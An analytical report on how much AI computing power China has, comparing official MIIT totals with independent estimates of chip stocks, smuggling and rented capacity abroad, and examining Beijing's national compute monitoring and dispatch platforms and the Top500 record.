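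Among Chinese-made chips, Huawei accounts for 701,000 H100-equivalents, from about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 faster 910Cs. Nine other makers, including Alibaba and Baidu, add about 204,000. Some of their sales figures stop in mid-2025. Zakaria left out the smallest makers and did not subtract chips that have burned out.

Estimates of Huawei's output have changed a lot. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that Huawei had made 200,000 910Bs in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Nine months later, Zakaria used Epoch AI's figure of 1.25 million chips made since early 2024.

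### Working back from demand

The day after Zakaria's count appeared, ChinaTalk published a second part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino. He instead estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and then how many chips they need to do it.

Corvino estimated that inference used the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Business customers accounted for the largest share, about 50,000, based on his assumption that Chinese firms use 40 percent as much as American ones. He was least confident in his estimate of 45,000 for a group that includes government surveillance and military-related AI. Chips that serve users are never fully busy, so he assumed 55 percent utilization and estimated that the equivalent of 431,000 H100s were installed.

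To estimate the chips needed for training, he began with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised this by half, because he thinks Chinese labs underreport. He then added other labs' runs, failed experiments and research, for a total of about 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year. If training clusters work four months a year at 80 percent use, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so the work needs 128,000 chips.

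Together these make about 558,000 H100-equivalents, the smallest fleet that could do the work. Corvino then divided this by 20 percent, his estimate of the share of China's purchased chips that are working at a given moment. The result was 2.8 million, almost exactly Zakaria's total. At 10 percent it would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million. He based the 20 percent on conversations and on the range others had proposed. MIIT's 71.4 percent "utilization", which Xinhua reported for June 2026, can't replace his estimate because it probably measures rack occupancy.

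The last step also appears to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 figure already allows for inference chips waiting for requests and training chips sitting idle eight months a year. By Corvino's figures, an average of 237,000 inference chips and about 34,000 training chips are working at any moment. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, half his result.

Zakaria and Corvino took the agreement between their totals as a sign that their estimates were roughly right, but that agreement depends on a percentage nobody has measured. The demand estimate is more useful as a minimum. China needs at least several hundred thousand H100-equivalents to run its publicly visible AI services, and the official total is well above that.

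### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is a public database that attributes the world's AI chips to their owners, mainly using sellers' revenue. Its China category covers chips sold to companies based there, wherever the chips are. Sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so the database can count chips months before a data center switches them on.

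The database did not include smuggled chips until 30 April 2026. The day before, Epoch AI had published *Diversion and resale* (2026), in which Isabel Juniewicz estimated the number of smuggled chips by calculating the flow at both the selling and buying ends of the trade.

On the export side, indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Most of these come from two cases, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Juniewicz discounted the allegations because some may be false, then scaled them up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is exposed. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

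Reporters had found dozens of dealers in China. She multiplied the number of dealers by their likely yearly sales and added chips that buyers obtain without a dealer, which gave 700,000. Combining the two calculations gave a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

According to Epoch AI, the 300,000 allegedly smuggled chips equal about a quarter of the chips China had imported legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million chips from those two sources. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million. Zakaria's subtotal of 1.82 million is similar, but it includes fewer smuggled chips and more that were legally imported or made in China.

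Evidence since April is mixed. According to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in a late-2025 audit but later said it had located "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald also cites a press report, based on two people's accounts, that shipments took about 240,000 banned chips into China. If true, one network moved about half as many chips as the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimated for the whole trade through 2025.

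### Whether the match confirms the official total

The difference in number formats matters little. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI compare chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, while MIIT's total is in 16-bit. Most AI chips, including the H100, are about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so their speed relative to an H100 hardly changes. An H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100 in either format. The 910B is an exception, at 0.34 in ChinaTalk's count and 0.38 in 16-bit, but correcting it would add only about 26,000 H100-equivalents.

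Official totals and independent counts both use advertised peak speeds, so a chip's actual speed doesn't affect whether they match. But the chips may deliver less computing power than the totals suggest. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance, compared with 76 percent based on advertised peaks. Counting each 910C at 60 percent would reduce ChinaTalk's total by about 109,000 H100 equivalents. Software problems and failures in large clusters could reduce it further.

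Zakaria's subtotal corresponds to roughly 4.8 million physical chips, averaging 0.38 of an H100 each. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains why such a fleet is weaker than its total suggests. It compares two imaginary countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each, one with 1.55 million mostly fast chips and the other with 7 million mostly slow ones. The second country must spread a large model over many more chips, which spend much of their time exchanging data over a network slower than a chip's own memory. Adding chips eventually stops helping. China's average speed per chip is much closer to the second country's.

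The dates are a more serious problem for the match. Nearly all of the 463,000 legally imported H100-equivalents had been sold by April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20. With Zakaria's estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024 and half of the estimate for 2025, China would have had about 760,000 by mid-2025, excluding Chinese-made chips. MIIT's total for June 2025 converts to 800,000 H100-equivalents. If Chinese makers had delivered even half of their 904,000 by then, the official total was about a third below the chip count.

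MIIT's total then rose by the equivalent of 811,000 H100s in six months, while China legally imported hardly any chips. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would have supplied the equivalent of 156,000 by ChinaTalk's estimate or 240,000 by Epoch AI's. Even if Chinese makers had supplied another 452,000, half of everything they had ever sold, 120,000 to 200,000 would remain unexplained. The rest probably came from chips that companies had bought earlier and only then switched on, or from sites that MIIT had not previously counted. The two counts therefore agree at the end of 2025 partly because MIIT's total was adding chips acquired earlier.

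From December 2025 to September 2026, the official total grew by another million H100-equivalents. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered China under licenses that Washington began granting in December 2025, and on this measure an H200 is as fast as an H100. ChinaTalk expected Huawei to make 300,000 to 600,000 910Cs in all of 2026, or at most 460,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling at Epoch AI's 2025 rate would add about 360,000 in nine months. Even with the highest of these figures, smaller Chinese makers would have to supply about 150,000 to account for the growth, three-quarters of what ChinaTalk attributes to them for all previous years combined.

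The Chinese press gives higher production figures. Huxiu estimates 2.6 million AI chips a year, which would be about 720,000 H100-equivalents in nine months if the chips were as fast as the average Chinese chip in ChinaTalk's count. Together with smuggling, that would explain the growth, so the September total is plausible if Huxiu is right about production, but hard to explain if ChinaTalk is right.

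The outside counts also share much of their data. ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI and its starting point for smuggling from CNAS. Epoch AI built part of its smuggling model on the same CNAS work. An error in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output would appear in both totals. MIIT's figure doesn't seem to depend on any of them, so its rough agreement with them is still some evidence against a total that is, say, three times too high.

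The match is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing. Adding up the low ends of Zakaria's ranges gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents inside China, and adding up the high ends gives 3.0 million. This exaggerates the spread, because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but treating them as independent still gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million. The official totals for December 2025 and September 2026 both fall within that range. The range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.15 million H100-equivalents, enough for 115 clusters like the one in the 90-day example.

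Counting individual sites gives a firmer result where possible. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses company disclosures and satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate that one Huawei data center in Hohhot had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 80 EFLOPS, in November 2026. The city reported about 120 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of 2025. This one site could plausibly account for much of that total, though the two figures are almost a year apart. But such counts cover few Chinese sites, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the resulting totals for China as a lower bound.

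### Whether the official total includes smuggled chips

MIIT has not said whether its total includes chips imported in breach of American export controls, and comparing the total with outside counts doesn't settle the question. For the end of 2025, the outside counts give 1.2 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents without smuggled chips and 1.8 to 1.9 million with them. The official total of 1.6 million lies between these ranges. Operators could be reporting about half of their smuggled chips, or they could be reporting none while Chinese factories produced more than analysts think.

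There are reasons to expect the official count to include at least some restricted chips. Selling them is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI, so owners need not fear Chinese law. Restricted chips also appear in other official Chinese records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes how the research organization C4ADS used government records to trace them to Chinese buyers, including universities.

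Customs data also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. If smuggled servers account for the difference, buyers declared them to Chinese officials after sellers hid them from Malaysian officials.

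However, a chip that appears in import records isn't necessarily counted in MIIT's total, because MIIT relies on reports from the companies that run data centers. Grunewald describes financing documents in which the AI developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. An operator's report could easily omit chips with owners like these.

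Counting smuggled chips could change which supplier leads. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. That is true of legal sales, which ChinaTalk puts at 701,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 441,000 for Nvidia. But if nearly all the smuggled chips are Nvidia's, as the known cases suggest, Nvidia's total is about 890,000, still more than Huawei's.

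### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents shouldn't be compared with the official 2.6 million for September 2026, because it includes a million in other countries, while MIIT surveys facilities in China.

Chinese companies can legally rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The 15,000 chips have a combined peak of about 34 EFLOPS. Running at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, they would perform about 10^26 operations, more than three times as many as the 90-day example. China's capacity figures would not show where such a run took place.

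Zakaria estimated rented capacity with a simulation that used ranges for known projects and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead set a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, the total from press reports of specific deals. The upper limit is about 9 million, the number available for rent worldwide after subtracting the chips that American AI labs use. King thinks the true figure is near the lower limit.

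ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large-scale training, citing the network delay between China and the foreign sites. The delay would rule out joining chips in Malaysia and China into one cluster, but a company could still run the whole job in Malaysia and download the model. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably a greater obstacle, as a reader of the article pointed out.

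### The claim of 6,000 times more "dark compute"

In April 2026, a South China Morning Post story suggested that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than public reports had indicated. The story is best known from a reprint in Malaysia's The Star, headlined *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. The 6,000 figure comes from dividing MIIT's March 2026 total of 1,882 EFLOPS by the combined speed of the Chinese machines in the Top500, which must have been about 0.3 EFLOPS.

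The Top500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by how quickly each one solves a standard set of equations with 64-bit numbers, while MIIT adds up theoretical peak speeds with 16-bit numbers. The article acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable and divides MIIT's total by 8 to 16. This gives 120 to 230 EFLOPS, which would reduce the ratio from 6,000 to between 380 and 730. Even the adjusted ratio is probably too high, because many AI chips lose far more speed than that in 64-bit arithmetic, as their designers left out most of the circuits for it.

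The remaining gap is due to the Top500's limited coverage. It lists single machines whose owners choose to submit a result, and Chinese owners have stopped submitting their best ones. The list is not an estimate of a country's total computing power, and it would omit Alibaba's cloud and Qingyang's data centers even if it included every Chinese supercomputer.

The same method would imply a huge hidden reserve in the United States. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone there and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the American share applies to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 14,000 EFLOPS. That is nearly 8,000 times the speed of El Capitan, the fastest American machine in the ranking, yet analysts compiled the figure largely from company accounts.

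The 1,882 EFLOPS convert to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, about what ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimated for China the same month from completely different data. The ministry had announced the number at a press conference, so it counts chips that China has reported. Secret computing power would consist of chips left out of the total, and the Top500 can't show how many there are.

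## How much can Beijing itself see through the national computing network?

The central government receives regular operating data on about 59 percent of the AI computing power it counts. At the end of July 2026, the national monitoring and dispatch platform covered 1,450 of the country's 2,450 EFLOPS. 高 and 向 (2026), in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*, reported both figures from an NDA statement. At the end of 2025, the platform could send jobs to only 110 EFLOPS, or 7 percent of the total at that date.

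### Three systems under two agencies

Officials speak of one national computing network, but the NDA and MIIT run separate systems with similar names.

| System | Agency | Purpose | Latest published coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and dispatch platform | NDA | Track load and assign jobs | 1,450 EFLOPS, summer 2026 |
| China Computing Power Platform | MIIT | Register, monitoring and online market | 31 provincial platforms, September 2026 |
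| Interconnection nodes | MIIT | Common identifiers and interfaces | 17 regional nodes approved, September 2026 |

The NDA's platform still has "test and verification" in its full name. Its monitoring system runs at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, where a screen shows data from computing centers around the country. In August 2026 more than 20 dispatch operators, which match customers' jobs with available chips, joined the platform, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026).

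MIIT's China Computing Power Platform includes the online register where Shanghai's data centers must list their sites, and a "computing supermarket" where suppliers advertise capacity. By September 2026 the supermarket had more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 suppliers and some 2,000 products, according to Economic Daily's *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (2026). These figures don't show how much of the country's computing the ministry monitors.

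The third system comes from MIIT's May 2025 plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*. Under the plan, each pool of computing gets a standard identifier that encodes its owner, industry, location, type and specifications. Suppliers are to open common interfaces that let other platforms look up their capacity and send them work. Regional and industry nodes register the suppliers and sit under a national node.

The national supercomputing internet, which is separate from these three networks, linked up with centers in seven cities in August 2025, Huanqiu reported. Telecom operators and local governments have also built their own networks. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026) describes the result as a set of local networks, some organized by industry and some by region, and lists weak dispatch among the problems.

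### What a connected center sends

The NDA's platform collects data on the location, load and utilization of computing resources, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). The national committee for data standards has issued nine technical documents on the network, but local documents give a better idea of the data a center might transmit.

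Xiamen, home of the Siming center, published a detailed specification for its city platform in November 2025, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档*. Every day, a center has to send:

- a list of its AI cards, with each card's brand, model, speed and server
- the name, registration number and industry of each customer
- the computing each customer rented that day, divided into Chinese and Nvidia chips
- 24 hourly readings per customer of GPU load, GPU memory and network use

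Centers also upload their contracts, with the price, the start and end dates and a code for the intended use.

With this information, a city official could probably spot a long training run, because one customer would keep a large block of chips busy continuously for weeks, with steady network traffic. The official would not learn what the customer was training. The 13 codes for intended use include smart transport, medicine and farming, but none covers developing a general-purpose AI model.

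Some of the fields are less informative than they look. The center's overall "GPU use rate" is the share of its capacity that it has rented out, so a center that rents out 50 of its 100 PFLOPS reports 50 percent even if the customer's chips are idle. Only the hourly readings show real load. The center enters the top of the maker's range as a card's speed, and the specification doesn't name a number format. If the national platform received only totals from such a system, its data would have the same weaknesses, and it would lack the hourly readings that could correct them.

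The Xiamen system also covers capacity that centers rent to customers. A company that trains its own model on its own chips would produce no customer entry or contract.

A draft standard from Guangxi, *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026), goes further. It would require monitoring platforms to read GPU load at least once a minute, record each job's type, priority and duration, and keep real-time data for at least three months and historical data for at least a year. The draft comes from a regional e-commerce federation and has little authority, and its English title belongs to a different standard, on clinical examinations. It does show that Chinese engineers consider job-level monitoring practical, but it isn't evidence that anyone does it nationally.

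### Whether centers must connect

Data centers must by law answer official statistical surveys, which are periodic. Monitored centers send data continuously, but the published plans do not impose a general duty to connect for monitoring.

MIIT's May 2025 plan covers only "public" computing power. It doesn't define the term, which appears to mean capacity that owners offer to others. The plan mostly encourages companies to take part. MIIT wants the leading computing companies to connect their public capacity by the end of 2026, and nearly all public capacity in the country to use the common standards by 2028. Neither target covers chips that an internet company keeps for itself.

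The ministry's rules for the nodes are stricter for companies that want to sell through them. Under *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the plan for building the nodes, a supplier must register, obtain an identifier and have the national node record it before entering the market. The regional node then collects data on the supplier's business and sends it to the national node. Local telecom regulators run the identifier and security-monitoring systems, so they have direct access to the data. But an owner that doesn't want to sell computing through a node can avoid all of this.

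The requirements may be getting tighter. The Guangxi draft cites a 2026 notice from MIIT's general office on fully rolling out automated monitoring of computing power, though the notice's title doesn't show whether a private company can refuse. In June 2026, however, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, according to Science and Technology Daily.

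The government can also get information without the platform. It can ask the three telecom operators, which it owns, and energy inspectors can enter large sites. If officials suspected a private company of running a particular job, they could presumably demand an answer. The platform's coverage therefore shows what Beijing sees routinely, and Beijing could learn more about any site it already had reason to examine.

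### From counting chips to assigning jobs

A center can send data to a platform without accepting jobs from it, but news reports often treat "monitored" and "connected" as the same thing.

| Level | Meaning | Latest national figure |
|---|---|---|
| Counted | Included in the official total | 2,450 EFLOPS, July 2026 |
| Monitored | Sends operating data to the NDA's platform | 1,450 EFLOPS, summer 2026 |
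| Connected | Other platforms can find it and exchange requests with it | None published |
| Available for dispatch | The platform can assign jobs to it | 110 EFLOPS, end of 2025 |

The last figure comes from the NDA's yearly report, as relayed by CCPIT. The platform was monitoring 1,129 facilities at that date, about twice the number of AI centers Huxiu counted in mid-2026, so many of the monitored facilities must be ordinary data centers or AI sites too small for Huxiu's count.

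The NDA has not explained whether the 110 EFLOPS were idle at the time or whether the platform could just reach them. The figure is small either way, given that Chongqing alone aims to have 100 EFLOPS available for dispatch by 2027. The 110 EFLOPS equal the combined peak of 11 clusters like the one in the 90-day example, but the total is spread across many sites, and the NDA has not published the size of the largest block that one customer could use.

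### The share fell during 2026

The platform covered a larger share of the country's AI computing in the spring than in the summer:

| Date | National total (EFLOPS) | Monitored (EFLOPS) | Share | Not monitored (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | 1,880 | 1,370 | about 72% | 510 |
| End of July 2026 | 2,450 | 1,450 | 59% | 1,000 |

The March figures are from CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster. Over the next four months, the total rose by 570 EFLOPS but the monitored part rose by only 80, so the unmonitored part almost doubled.

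Science and Technology Daily wrote on 1 August that the platform was connected to "approximately 70 percent" of the country's AI computing. This seems to contradict the 59 percent, but the newspaper gave no date for its figure, which is close to the March share that People's Daily was still using in June. The NDA's new numbers, released four weeks after the article, are the better guide to mid-2026. A People's Daily headline from September put the share at over 60 percent, which is what the newspaper would get by dividing 1,450 EFLOPS by the NDA's June total of 2,400.

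Some of the fall may be due to a change in the NDA's total. The NDA and MIIT had almost the same figure in March, but in June the NDA's was 215 EFLOPS higher. If MIIT's national total grew steadily between June and September, it was probably around 2,320 EFLOPS at the end of July. The monitored share would then have been about 62 percent and the remainder around 870 EFLOPS. That is still a drop of ten percentage points, so the difference between the two counts can't explain most of the fall.

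### Who owns the other 1,000 EFLOPS

The unmonitored capacity is equivalent to about a million H100s, or the combined peak of 100 clusters like the one in the 90-day example. The NDA has not published a list of who owns this capacity, but it has released enough information to rule out the explanation that most of it is in remote places the platform hasn't reached.

According to Wang and Wu, the platform covers the ten clusters in the eight hubs and some regions outside the hubs. The NDA says that the hubs, together with three zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply, have over 85 percent of the country's AI computing. The rest of the country therefore has at most 15 percent of the national total of 2,450 EFLOPS, or about 370 EFLOPS. Even if the platform monitored none of this capacity, at least 630 EFLOPS of the unmonitored capacity must be inside the hubs and the three zones.

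The clusters cover only part of each hub. The Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub, for example, includes all of Beijing, but its cluster is in Zhangjiakou, about 160 kilometers away. A data center in a Beijing suburb would count toward the hub's share of the national total but could still be outside the monitored area. The same is true of data centers in much of Guangdong and the Yangtze delta, where the large internet companies have many of their customers and staff.

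Internet companies are the most likely owners of much of the unmonitored capacity. If they still had the 52 percent share that CAICT estimated for 2023, they owned about 1,270 EFLOPS in July 2026, more than all the unmonitored capacity. In that case, some of their chips must have been monitored, perhaps those in the western clusters or those they rent out. But they have the least reason to accept monitoring of their own training clusters, which the interconnection plan doesn't cover.

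New construction probably accounts for another part. The operator of a hall that opened in June may have reported its capacity before connecting the monitoring software. If so, much of the increase since March could disappear within a few months. Such delays less easily explain the 510 EFLOPS that were already unmonitored in March, though some of that capacity was also new at the time.

If internet companies do own most of the remainder, the computing power the platform misses belongs largely to China's most experienced model developers. Beijing could watch city platforms and telecom operators, whose centers tend to be smaller or less busy, more easily than it could watch Alibaba or ByteDance.

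### The claim that monitoring covers the whole country

At an industry conference in September 2026, MIIT announced that China had achieved what China Daily translated as "integrated, coordinated monitoring" of computing power nationwide. The claim is about the ministry's own platform, not the NDA's, so the 59 percent figure doesn't directly refute it.

The ministry's evidence was that its platform was linking up with those of all 31 provincial-level regions. This was fast progress, since only ten had joined by August 2025, when the plan was to reach 20 by the end of that year and all 31 by 2028 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). But a link to a province's platform gives the ministry only the data the province has collected. If a large private cluster in Guangdong sends nothing to Guangdong's platform, the ministry can't see the cluster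 through the link.

MIIT published no figure for the share of facilities or capacity that its platform monitors. According to Xinhua, CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, spoke of having promoted the connection of the 31 platforms and said the country's computing resources "can" now be ascertained, which doesn't mean that a count has been completed. The account in People's Posts and Telecommunications News, MIIT's own newspaper, still listed unclear resource counts and delayed monitoring among the problems China faces.

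Others in the government and industry also treated the work as unfinished. Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) reported that the State Council, China's cabinet, called for stronger monitoring and dispatch at a meeting shortly before the conference. At the conference, China Telecom's general manager, Liu Guiqing, listed nationwide monitoring among the technologies that companies still needed to develop together, according to Science and Technology Daily. MIIT's and the NDA's totals for June also differed by 10 percent, and they should have been closer if both agencies could see nearly all the chips.

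MIIT's statement is therefore a credible description of how the agencies have organized monitoring, with a channel to the center in place or being set up in every province. But it is weak evidence that the ministry can see most individual clusters.

### Why dispatch lags behind monitoring

The platform only has to receive data from a center to monitor it. Dispatching a job there also requires chips that can run the customer's program, a connection fast enough for the customer's data, an agreed price and an owner willing to take the job.

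The hardest technical problem is the mix of incompatible chips, which also hampers individual centers. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which summarizes a 2025 Reuters report, suggests that a national cloud might have to let customers choose the type of hardware. The national pool would then be split by chip brand.

Slow links were another obstacle in that report, as many western centers could not meet the government's 20-millisecond target for delays. According to the NDRC, the delay from every province to the eight hubs had fallen below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2025. Some western centers still have longer delays, up to 100 milliseconds to Shanghai, possibly because of local lines that the NDRC's figure leaves out.

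Network delay matters little for training, but large datasets can take a long time to transfer. Moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes more than nine days, even at full speed. A 400-gigabit-per-second line would take under six hours, but a customer with a modest job is unlikely to have one.

There is less direct evidence that owners are reluctant to offer their chips, because the agencies don't publish how many have declined. But owners have clear reasons to decline. A busy center has nothing to gain from a platform. The Weiqiao Guoke center, which trains industrial models, told Economic Daily that it was using nearly 100 percent of its capacity, and Alibaba has reported almost no idle cards. A cloud company with spare capacity can sell it directly, without showing a government platform its prices and customers.

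Local platforms with idle chips have the most to gain from dispatch, but their chips are often the hardest to use, so dispatch may mainly attract capacity that customers have already chosen not to use. The agencies also haven't agreed on how to measure the computing power they would be trading. At the September conference, Liu was still asking for common identifiers, metering and trading rules, 16 months after MIIT had made identifiers and rules a goal for 2026.

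Dispatching jobs is easier when one company controls most of the machines. China Mobile's Hubei branch has 27 city-level data centers and 42 computing sites open or under construction, and it has added idle capacity from other owners in the province. Its software can choose a site for each job because the company operates the network and most of the equipment. The NDA has to get competing companies and local governments to cooperate.

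## What do the published figures leave out?

The national total gives the combined peak speed of China's AI chips, but not where the chips are, who owns them or what they compute. Government agencies have much of this information but do not publish it. They seem to know less about who owns the chips in rented halls, and even less about the jobs that run on them.

### Six missing details

| Detail | What outsiders can find | What officials appear to have |
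|---|---|---|
| Sites | Some names, from tenders and news; a count of 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips | Operators' entries in MIIT's register |
| Owners | Shares by industry and by type of operator | Names of operators, but perhaps not of everyone who owns chips in their halls |
| Chip models and numbers | Sales estimates and some tenders | Lists of individual cards in at least one city, Xiamen; no sign of a national list |
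| Cluster sizes | A few company announcements | Capacity per site; no sign of a record of how many chips can train one model together |
| Tenants | Very few names | Customers' names on city platforms and in voucher files |
| Workloads | Almost nothing | Load readings and broad purpose codes; apparently not the content of jobs |

MIIT could fill the first gap most easily, since it already has a register of sites. Chinese statistical law forbids officials from identifying individual respondents, which may be why MIIT hasn't published the register. The law would not prevent a national breakdown by type of owner, or by Chinese and foreign chips, but MIIT publishes neither.

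Even a mandatory purchase notice can omit the number of chips. The national supercomputing center in Jinan bought two Nvidia products in June 2026 for 148,500 yuan. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found that the notice gave the quantity as "one batch" and the brand as the reseller's own. A Peking University hospital project bought restricted Nvidia network switches, Dell storage and Huawei servers as a single lot, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The fact sheet also lists a contract for CAICT, the academy that writes the bluebook on national computing power, to buy four restricted Nvidia A100s.

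Tenants' identities are usually a commercial secret. In October 2026 the technology company Sharetronic Data received an order for AI cloud computing worth up to 37.5 billion yuan over five years from a customer it did not name, according to Yicai Global's *China's Sharetronic Data Secures USD5.6 Billion AI Computing Cloud Service Contract*. At the 10 yuan per card-hour assumed earlier for vouchers, the full amount would pay for about 86,000 cards running around the clock for five years. If each card had a peak of 1 PFLOPS, their combined peak would be more than eight times that of the cluster in the 90-day example.

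### How China's fastest machines left the Top500

Supercomputers are the best-documented case of missing data because outsiders can compare Chinese disclosures with the Top500 ranking. Chinese machines led that ranking from 2013 to 2017, first Tianhe-2A and then, from 2016, Sunway TaihuLight.

Their successors never appeared in the Top500 ranking. Morgan's *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (2026) describes two, using leaks and his own estimates. OceanLight, in Qingdao, was reportedly running by March 2021 and reached about 1.2 EFLOPS on the ranking's standard test. A prototype of Tianhe-3, in Guangzhou, reached 1.3 EFLOPS later that year. The American machine Frontier, which the Top500 recognized in 2022 as the first to pass 1 EFLOPS, scored 1.19 by Morgan's figures. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's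 reign* recounts that both Chinese machines became known through papers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award.

Journalists date the withdrawal differently. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) puts it in 2017, Tom's Hardware around 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) in 2023. The dates probably refer to different things. TaihuLight last led the list in 2017, and OceanLight would have been due to enter in 2021. But China still had 173 systems on the list in mid-2022, more than any other country, so smaller machines remained. The June 2023 list contained no new Chinese machines, and neither did a later one, according to DIGITIMES.

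Most explanations for the halt in Chinese submissions involve American sanctions. In 2015, while Tianhe-2 was the world's fastest computer, Washington blocked technology exports to four Chinese facilities linked to it. By 2022 it had blacklisted at least 12 Chinese supercomputing organizations. That year, a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*) that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions. The newspaper also quoted a Global Times commentary warning that Chinese companies that did well in the ranking might be blacklisted.

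Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit to the list. That suggests an instruction from above, but the government does not appear to have published one. An expert quoted in *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) offered a more specific reason, guessing that the Taiwanese company TSMC was making the chips and that a listing could have led Washington to stop it.

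China's computer society publishes its own list of the country's 100 fastest machines, which also omits the exascale machines (those above 1 EFLOPS). The top entry has no proper name, only a description that insideHPC translated as "Supercomputing center host system, heterogeneous many-core processor". Its measured speed is 487.94 PFLOPS, according to DatacenterDynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*.

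These omissions may carry over into official estimates. CAICT based its 2023 supercomputer total of 5.1 EFLOPS (in FP32) on the two rankings and data from manufacturers. It also wrote that the world had two exascale machines, both American. Morgan estimated that the finished Tianhe-3 had a peak of about 2 EFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic at the end of 2023, or 40 percent of CAICT's total before conversion to FP32. Unless manufacturers supplied the missing numbers privately, CAICT's total excludes the country's best supercomputers. Including them would barely change the AI total of 2,592 EFLOPS, since they would add only a few EFLOPS.

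### What LineShine's owners disclosed

In June 2026 the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen entered a new machine, LineShine (灵晟), in the TOP500 list and took first place. LineShine scored 2.198 EFLOPS, ahead of the American El Capitan's 1.809, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Until then, the fastest Chinese machine on the list had scored less than 0.1 EFLOPS, although China had owned much faster unlisted machines for five years. This single submission raised China's best listed speed more than twentyfold.

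The fullest public account is by Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*. LineShine has more than 22,000 nodes, each with two processors of 304 cores. It draws about 42 megawatts and has no separate AI chips, because its designers built circuits for AI arithmetic into the main processors. Its peak speed depends on the number format:

| Format | Peak speed (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|
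| FP64 | 2.7 |
| FP32 | 5.4 |
| FP16 | 11 |

Dongarra notes that the exact processor model, the manufacturing process and the manufacturer "are not stated". Morgan attributes the design to the Shenzhen center and Huawei, but another company could have manufactured the chips. Some published details also conflict. Dongarra's report lists 32 gigabytes of fast memory per processor in one place and 64 in another.

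LineShine's FP16 figure is slightly higher than the peak of the 10,000-chip cluster in the 90-day example, so at the same 40 percent of peak it would finish that run in about 82 days. It might well fall short of 40 percent on a large language model, since Tom's Hardware says it isn't a world-leading machine for AI training and it came only fourth in a test closer to AI work. But researchers have already used it to train scientific models with a billion parameters. CAICT counts shipments of AI servers to measure AI computing, so its method would leave LineShine out and count it as a supercomputer instead. MIIT has not explained how its own total treats such a machine.

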